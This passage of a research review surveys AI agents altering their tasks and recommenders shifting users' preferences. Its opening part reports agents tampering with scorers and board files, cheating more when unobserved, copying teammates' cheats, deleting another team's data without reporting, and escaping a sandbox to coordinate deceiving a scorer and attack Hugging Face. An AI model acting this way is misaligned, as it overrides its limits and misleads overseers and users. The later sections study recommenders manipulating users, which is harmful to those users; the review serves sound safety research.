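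Agents also alter other parts of a task. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models such as o3 had tampered with the timing function to fool the scoring program. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models were told to beat a chess program that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. Rewriting the board is a clear case of changing the task instead of doing it, although an instruction to win an unwinnable game is a poor specification.

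### What the cheating rates count

The models in those experiments are now more than a year old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little.

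According to Faisal, cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The overall rate combines these, so it does not show how often agents altered their surroundings. An agent can cross a boundary just by reading something. NIST has a separate category for one such case, "solution contamination", where an agent finds information about the answer that it was not meant to have. Like Kirsh's lion on the hill, that agent hasn't reshaped anything. A benchmark can measure these categories separately. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), for example, includes a separate check for edited test files.

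One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows why the categories are hard to apply. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The task was to delete files, so the agent had to change its surroundings. The damage to the other team looks like a by-product, and a vague request may be partly to blame. Still, an agent could check who uses a file before deleting it.

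Low rates also need caution, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) added one sentence to the instructions for an artificial task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

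Public reports suggest that users complain more often about agents doing too much than about agents tampering with tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and put 43.4% under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and 1.2% under test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than an altered test.

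### Changes that reach other agents

When agents share a workspace, what one leaves behind becomes part of the others' surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

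Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. This can't be explained by agents reasonably treating an approved submission as evidence of what the people in charge want. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

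The agent that submits the first cheat in such a record is trying to pass its own test. The effect on its teammates is a side effect that lasts after the agent has finished. Nothing in these results suggests that agents left cheats in the record to influence others.

An incident in July 2026 looks more deliberate. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Discussing how to fool a scorer before doing it is evidence of planning, although training may also have rewarded similar behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the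 agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find the test's answers. This fits an excessive pursuit of the score, and the planning need not have been directed at Hugging Face.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists such cases, some of them from METR's own evaluations. In 25 cases, the agent overstepped its instructions and showed some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

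## When does a learning system gain by changing its users?

Online platforms hold far more videos, posts and articles than anyone could look through, so they use programs called *recommenders* to choose what each person sees. A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, shows the most likely ones, and learns from what the user does next. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the way to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what the user likes. A recommender can more easily find items that a predictable person will click on, and Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

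Some invented numbers show where the gain comes from. Suppose a recommender has 100 users and tries to predict what each will click on. It is right 90% of the time for 50 of them and 60% of the time for the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Then half of the second group leaves. The accuracy becomes

(50 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.6) / 75 = 80%,

although no prediction has improved. If those 25 people had stayed and become as predictable as the first group, accuracy would have risen to 82.5%.

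Whether the system gains depends on what its score counts. When 25 people leave, the expected number of correct predictions per round falls from 75 to 60, so driving them away would hurt a system scored on the total. Making them more predictable raises the total to 82.5, which raises its score on either measure.

The argument also applies to systems that don't count clicks. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that even a machine built to learn and serve a person's preferences might gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does.

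This shows only that an incentive can exist. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations suggest recommenders do learn to manipulate users in this way, but that social media companies' secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that could test it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubts that existing ones do. People are hard to change, so the gain may be tiny compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. Clicks can also become more predictable without a *preference shift*, a change in what the person wants, as when a recommender introduces someone to a channel they turn out to enjoy.

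### Incentives that training hides or reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the first published tests of whether a learning algorithm picks up incentives of this kind. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's incoming data caused by the system's own outputs. It can change who the users are, as when hard-to-predict users leave, or how a given user responds. Some of these shifts are desirable. For example, a program that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

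Krueger and colleagues distinguish three senses of "incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, a recommender may be able to raise its accuracy by driving some users away, but if its training ignores how its choices affect who uses it later, it has no way to learn this.

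A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that any learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1 and the error is the squared difference between prediction and result, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error now, on average, and removes 1 at the next step. The program fails the test if it does this, because the designers want it to predict well, not to make the numbers easier to predict.

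The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other ("defecting") but both do better if neither does. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more at the current step, but it lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns more in the long run than one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to value only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve the situation it will face next.

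Ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but *population-based training* often failed them. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. It failed more often when the population was large and the intervals were short.

One reason is that this method compares learners after several steps, when their earlier actions have begun to take effect. But the agents in the second test sometimes cooperated even when they were compared after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −½. Selection therefore favours the cooperator, even though nothing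 in the training compared rewards over time.

Q-learning, the method that Stewart and Chandrasekharan's foragers used, can be misled by the same correlation even without a population. If an agent mostly repeats its previous action, its estimate of the reward for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, so cooperating looks about as good as defecting. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, and some failures lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

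However, the Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, only 10 failed. Every run started the agent with a made-up memory of defecting and getting a bad result, and with cooperation set as its previous move. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures of population-based training are stronger evidence because they occurred without this special setup, and they also seem more relevant to real platforms. A company that repeatedly compares versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the best metrics is running a similar selection process by hand, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

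Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between several copies of the environment. A learner that makes its surroundings easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In both tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The exception was small populations with very short intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

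### A simulated news recommender

The researchers then built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender puts one article at the top of the page. Users become more loyal, and so visit more often, in proportion to how much they like that article. They also become more interested in its topic, whatever it is. This second effect is based on evidence that people find a story more believable after seeing it before. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will pick.

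These rules guarantee some drift, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training adds to it. They ran 20 matched trials with and without selection, which kept the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the service.

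More accurate recommenders might cause more drift because they show people more of what they already like. To check this, the researchers compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those trained with selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation, which Krueger and colleagues call extremely crude, and the results held only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the user types started out about equally common.

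Context swapping didn't work for the news recommenders. The copies of the news service began with the same users but became different over time, so a recommender moved to another copy could face readers who wanted something different. Swapping mostly made it harder for recommenders to learn.

### Drawing the incentive

In the toy news service, the researchers could write down exactly how articles change readers. A designer who knows only roughly what affects what can still look for incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, which has points for the decision, the reward and everything relevant in between, and arrows from causes to effects.

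*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence who falls ill and so has no incentive to control illness.

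They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. For a recommender, the chain is

choice of posts → user's opinions → clicks.

The system can therefore gain by changing a user's opinions only if the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the reward. If the diagram has arrows for both effects, a gain is possible, but the arrows don't show how large it would be or which opinions would produce it. So we can't tell from the diagram whether extreme users are more profitable.

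*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from an existing diagram. It doesn't predict that a particular learner will act on them. In Ward and colleagues' account, an agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the same chain exists, so a diagram can rule out an intention to change opinions but cannot establish one.

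### Removing the incentive

Designers can do little about the first arrow, since almost anything people read may affect what they think. Carey and colleagues propose cutting the second. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. If a recommender turned a moderate reader into an extremist, its reward would still depend on what the reader was predicted to click as a moderate.

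This works only if the click model leaves out the effects of opinion change, which can be done by training it on people who have each seen only one post. Opinions are also tied to other things the system may still be rewarded for, such as time spent online. If angry people stay online longer, the system could learn to make people angry even without any reward for changing their opinions. A fixed model also goes out of date as people's tastes change for ordinary reasons.

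Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are one example, since few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have. A *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

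expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent could push them into a river, and an ordinary agent does so and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. It can still respond to changes it didn't cause in the delicate part of its environment, here the person's position, so it will take the short way if the person falls in by accident.

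This is different from rewarding an agent for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to stop recommenders from changing people's minds with good arguments.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the toy news service with readers' interests as the delicate part. They left loyalty out, reasoning that a service may fairly win it by being good. When they scored recommenders for selection as if the recommenders had not influenced readers' interests, those interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping again did badly. It slowed drift at first, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more drift than with no remedy.

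This experiment comes close to the earlier test for learned reshaping because it removes the benefit of changed preferences and retrains the system. Some of the drift disappeared, so selection for accuracy had probably caused that part. The rest remained as a by-product. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see.

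The method therefore protects people only where unintended effects are harmless, a property Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily with the right touches but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. But if the articles that interest someone most would also radicalise them, a recommender could do harm just by recommending interesting articles. Stability is hard to prove, and designers must also decide what counts as delicate and find a way to observe it. Experiments alone can't supply the scores except for effects within a single step, so designers otherwise need a simulation or further assumptions about how people would have changed.

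Short-sighted training is another way to remove a system's incentive to change its users for later reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. They use influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while their agent has an incentive to control only those of the current step. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing by changing someone's tastes today to win more clicks next month.

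The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current choice, or from a single message that flatters the user. The overseer must also judge actions without seeing their outcomes, because when the judgement depended on outcomes, the agent could again learn harmful multi-step plans. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this problem by replacing the ideal overseer with trained models that estimate whether an action is intended or exploits the reward. The proof also covers only what the training objective rewards, which may differ from what the agent learns to do. A third of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners still cooperated, even though their objective was also short-sighted.

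### Predictions that change what they predict

A system's predictions can change people even if the system has no incentive to influence them and no long-term reward. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it affects the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

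In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to minimise its average error on data from a fixed source. If predictions are performative, the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and define its *performative risk* as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a case, such as a user and whether they clicked, ℓ is the model's error on that case, and E is the average. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data this one produced, so retraining it on that data changes nothing.

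Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same calculation works for clicks. Suppose half the visitors to a site are sports fans, and a program predicts whether each visitor will click on a sports article. If it predicted 50% for everyone, fans would click 70% of the time and the others 30%. But the site gives the article more space when the predicted chance of a click is higher. Each 10 points that a prediction is above or below 50% makes the visitor 2 points more or less likely to click.

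The program starts by predicting 70% for fans, and they click 74% of the time. It retrains and predicts 74%, and they click 74.8% of the time. With further retraining it settles at the stable point of 75%, where prediction and behaviour match. The optimal prediction is higher, at about 83%, even though fans would then click only about 77% of the time. Predicting too high adds a little error, but it also makes fans more predictable, which reduces error by more, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. In general, the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) above 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) above 50%, where μ is the fans' original tilt (0.2 here) and ε is the strength of the feedback (also 0.2).

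Both programs change what people do. Retraining does not account for how a prediction will affect the fans, so the rise from 70% to 75% is a by-product. A program that minimises performative risk does account for its influence, and gains by pushing further. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that the first approach judges predictions on the data they produced, while the second compares them with what other predictions would have produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says the field aims to find algorithms whose models do well on the data they bring about. A designer who makes a recommender optimal in this sense may therefore give it an incentive to steer its users that plain retraining lacked.

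Perdomo and colleagues prove that plain retraining converges on a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model never causes a large change in the data. Otherwise, it may never settle. They also prove that, under similar conditions, all stable and optimal points lie close together, though how close depends on the strength of the feedback. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable points arrive at the model with the highest performative risk.

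A low performative risk does not indicate whether the change was good for the people involved. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting accurate predictions from wanting a particular outcome. A doctor who predicts an illness hopes to prevent it, and so to make the prediction wrong. Accuracy is also a poor way to detect influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test on the resulting data could distinguish from the truth. At the stable point in the sports example, the program predicts 75% and fans click 75% of the time, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong. To discover that the program had raised the click rate from 70%, the auditor would need to know how fans behave without the program.

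## Do recommenders shift preferences in simulations?

Nobody can directly observe what people wanted before they used a recommender, or what they would have wanted without it. A platform's records show only what people clicked on while a particular recommender was running, and platforms rarely share those records. Many researchers therefore simulate users, so that they can read the users' preferences at every step and restart the same users with a different recommender. But simulations rest on assumptions about how users behave, as *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes.

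### How a simulated user works

A simulated user usually has a preference vector, a choice rule and an update rule. The preference vector is a list of numbers, such as 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for news. Each item has a vector too, and the item's appeal is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A pure comedy (1 for comedy, 0 for news) therefore has an appeal of 0.8. The choice rule turns appeal into the probability that the user picks the item. The update rule determines how the user's preferences change afterwards.

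Early simulations found that the loop between users and recommenders can go wrong without any intention to influence people. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found that when recommenders learn from behaviour their own recommendations have influenced, simulated users behave more alike without benefiting correspondingly more. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out conditions under which a user's interests become extreme. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports that they found this happens more slowly when the system picks some items at random from a large pool. But *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues' model treats users and items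 as independent, whereas many real recommenders infer one person's tastes from other people's.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use an update rule simple enough to analyse by hand:

new preferences ∝ p + η (p · q) q.

Here p is the user's preference vector, q is the item's vector, p · q is the item's appeal, and η is how impressionable the user is. The sign ∝ means the result is rescaled to length 1. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose an item has an appeal of 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and η is 0.5. Seeing the item once raises its appeal to about 0.65, and seeing it five times raises it to about 0.97.

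Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can do almost perfectly by picking any item the user likes even slightly and showing it forever. Compared with showing a perfect match at every step, the total appeal it loses stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender has found what someone wanted. This recommender benefits from changing its users' preferences, but that benefit isn't why it changes them, since it only repeats one item.

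If a recommender shows everyone the best available match and there are fewer items than users, people with slightly different tastes gather around the same items, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Showing each user a mixture of items works better. If a user's tastes lie halfway between two items, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel out on average. Dean and Morgenstern prove that such mixtures can keep preferences close to where they started, provided that the items are varied enough and users become less impressionable over time.

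### A recommender that drives users to one spot

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to predict such shifts before a company puts a recommender into use. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item's appeal is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's, so it runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. At each step the recommender supplies a feed with a certain mix of items, and the user picks one with probability

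P(item) ∝ share of the feed × e^(β × appeal).

The number β measures how consistently users pick what they like. When a perfect match and its opposite have equal shares of the feed, users are about 7 times as likely to pick the match if β is 1, and about 3,000 times as likely if β is 4. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° are therefore the most predictable and the easiest to keep engaged, which builds in the incentive that Russell described.

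The update rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, so they drift towards preferences that would make those feeds more enjoyable. They still give weight to what they like now. All users start with preferences around 130°.

Carroll and colleagues first ran a recommender that picked content at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. The researchers call this the "natural" shift, which may or may not be the right standard. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences into a narrow region around the other peak. A myopic recommender, trained only on immediate engagement, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

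Carroll and colleagues scored the recommenders by adding up the appeal of the items users picked. They calculated this score three times, using the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. They also trained *penalised* recommenders to maximise the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences | Total |
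|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-term recommender had the highest total. The myopic recommender's total was 40% lower than that, and the unpenalised long-term recommender's was 35% lower than the myopic one's. These percentages depend on giving the three judgements equal weight. The penalised recommender was bound to do well on the total because it was trained to maximise it.

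The separate columns are more informative. The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but the items users picked were worth about nothing by their initial standards. Penalising the recommender avoided this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might not consider the "slight expense" that Carroll and colleagues describe.

The myopic recommender could not have learned to shift users' preferences for the sake of later engagement, so the shift it caused was a by-product, and short-sighted training was not enough to prevent it. The long-term recommender had the same users and was trained the same way, except that later engagement counted. It shifted preferences more, which is good evidence that, in this simulation, counting later engagement caused the extra shift.

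A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them. They generated 10,000 histories of feeds and choices, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 to train a neural network to predict what users would pick next. The network recovered users' preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true update rule. It still had to be given the choice rule, but a somewhat inaccurate version did little harm.

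They then trained recommenders on users generated by this network and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised long-term recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice its actual score. A designer relying on the network would still have picked the better recommender.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

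A recommender can also learn a sequence of steps for changing someone. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates someone's opinions to increase their later engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can change a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. The system *exploits* tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This second definition closely matches the earlier test for learned reshaping.

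In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a program recommends 30 political posts to a user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't react at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

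Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%. Provoking the user therefore increases total clicks only if at least eight left-wing posts follow, which makes it useful near the beginning but not near the end.

The program, trained with Q-learning, found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, which they rarely clicked, and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists the kind of posts they already liked. It followed the same three stages with types of users that were not in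 its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred tampering from this pattern, without retraining the program in a world where posts have no effect. The inference is still strong, because the early right-wing posts make little sense unless they serve a later purpose. The centrists are also a partial control, since the strategy could not work on them and the program didn't use it.

However, the gain from tampering seems to have been small. A crude program that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward, although some of its random posts would have polarised users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that the learner kept arriving at the harmful strategy when a much less harmful one was nearly as good. But they chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, however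 small its advantage. A commercial system learning from noisy data about millions of people might never detect such a small gain.

Short-sighted training would probably have worked better here than in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, because users change in different ways in the two simulations. Here, a short-sighted recommender that had identified a left-wing user would have no incentive to show right-wing posts, the only posts that polarise that user. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift towards whatever fills their feed, so even a short-sighted recommender can shift them just by showing them content.

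### Do feedback loops make people's choices narrower?

Many simulations track what users consume but not what they prefer. Two recent papers by largely the same team seem to conflict on whether recommenders make each person's consumption more or less varied.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) began with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories. They simulated two more years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month on the simulated purchases. At each purchase, a customer picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose without recommendations.

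They measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. After two years, the average customer's purchases were more evenly spread at full adoption than at zero adoption, with a coefficient 11% to 35% lower depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, the purchases of all customers together were more concentrated. With LightGCN, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, which barely changed collective diversity and made customers' purchases less alike.

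The later paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used eight recommenders and added data from the music service Last.fm. At the end of the two years, higher adoption rates again often went with greater individual diversity, especially for music. But when the team fixed the adoption rate and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily with every recommender.

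Both results can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two years the average coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 among people who ignore recommendations, and from 0.3 to 0.5 among people who always follow them. Both groups' purchases have become less varied, but those of people who follow recommendations are still more varied than those of people who don't. The first paper compared the groups at the end, and the second also compared each group with its own past.

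The second paper concludes that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume, but its design doesn't establish that recommendations are responsible. The paper reports the decline at every adoption rate it tested, including zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation. Something else must be causing the decline there, most likely the rule for how simulated customers choose without recommendations. Under this rule, 40% of a customer's options are products that are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the customer has bought often, and only 20% are new to them. Customers who mostly choose among familiar and popular products will probably concentrate their purchases over time, with or without a recommender.

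The measure can also mislead. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0. Someone who buys coffee five times and five other products once each has a coefficient of 0.33, and so counts as less diverse despite buying three times as many kinds of product. Barlacchi and colleagues recognise this problem in their music results. With one recommender, listeners' coefficients fell because they spread their attention more evenly over artists they already knew, not because they explored new ones.

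The recommenders in both papers learn only to predict what people will consume, so any concentration they cause is a by-product. Neither paper shows that anyone's tastes changed. A customer who buys a recommended brand of vitamins may simply have taken the first acceptable option.

### The rule that researchers have to assume

These simulations use conflicting rules for updating a reader's preferences. Suppose a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article. In Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, the reader becomes more interested in right-wing articles. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, if the reader dislikes the article, their preferences move further away from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's reader becomes keener on left-wing posts and no less likely to click on right-wing ones. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a reader whose feed fills with such articles drifts towards them. There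 is also evidence that people get bored with content that is too similar, which would weaken a preference that these rules strengthen.

Each rule may be right for some people and some kinds of content, but the choice of rule affects which remedies look sensible. Adding opposing views to a one-sided feed would broaden readers' interests in the toy news service but polarise users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Assumptions about how simulated users choose without recommendations also matter. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing how simulated users choose significantly altered the predicted diversity, and they acknowledge that their own simulated customers ignore prices and have no brand loyalty.

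Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that researchers should base update rules on psychological experiments and then check that they produce plausible behaviour with many kinds of recommender. Carroll and colleagues learn the update rule from data, which is another improvement, but they have tested this only on simulated users whose true rule they wrote themselves. They also say that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they show that a system trained for long-term engagement can find and exploit a weakness in its users if they have one. Only evidence from real people can settle whether they have that weakness and whether it is large enough for a real recommender to find.

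## What have experiments on real platforms found?

Three questions need separate evidence from real platforms: whether a feed changes people, whether the change makes them easier to serve, and whether the recommender learned to cause the change because doing so increased its reward. Large randomised experiments address the first question, mostly for political views, and one experiment on a video platform comes close to addressing the second. None of these studies answers the third.

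### Does the feed change people?

The simplest test is to turn the recommender off for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign, conducted with Meta, which owns both. For three months, one group saw the newest posts first while the other kept the usual algorithmic feed.

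On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content than the algorithmic one, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics (2023), in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. People with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so switching to the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). But it did not significantly change their views on issues, their political knowledge or their *affective polarization* (hostility towards the other party).

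Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. Removing reshared posts more than halved the proportion of political news in people's feeds. People knew less about the news as a result, but were not significantly more or less polarised. Cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

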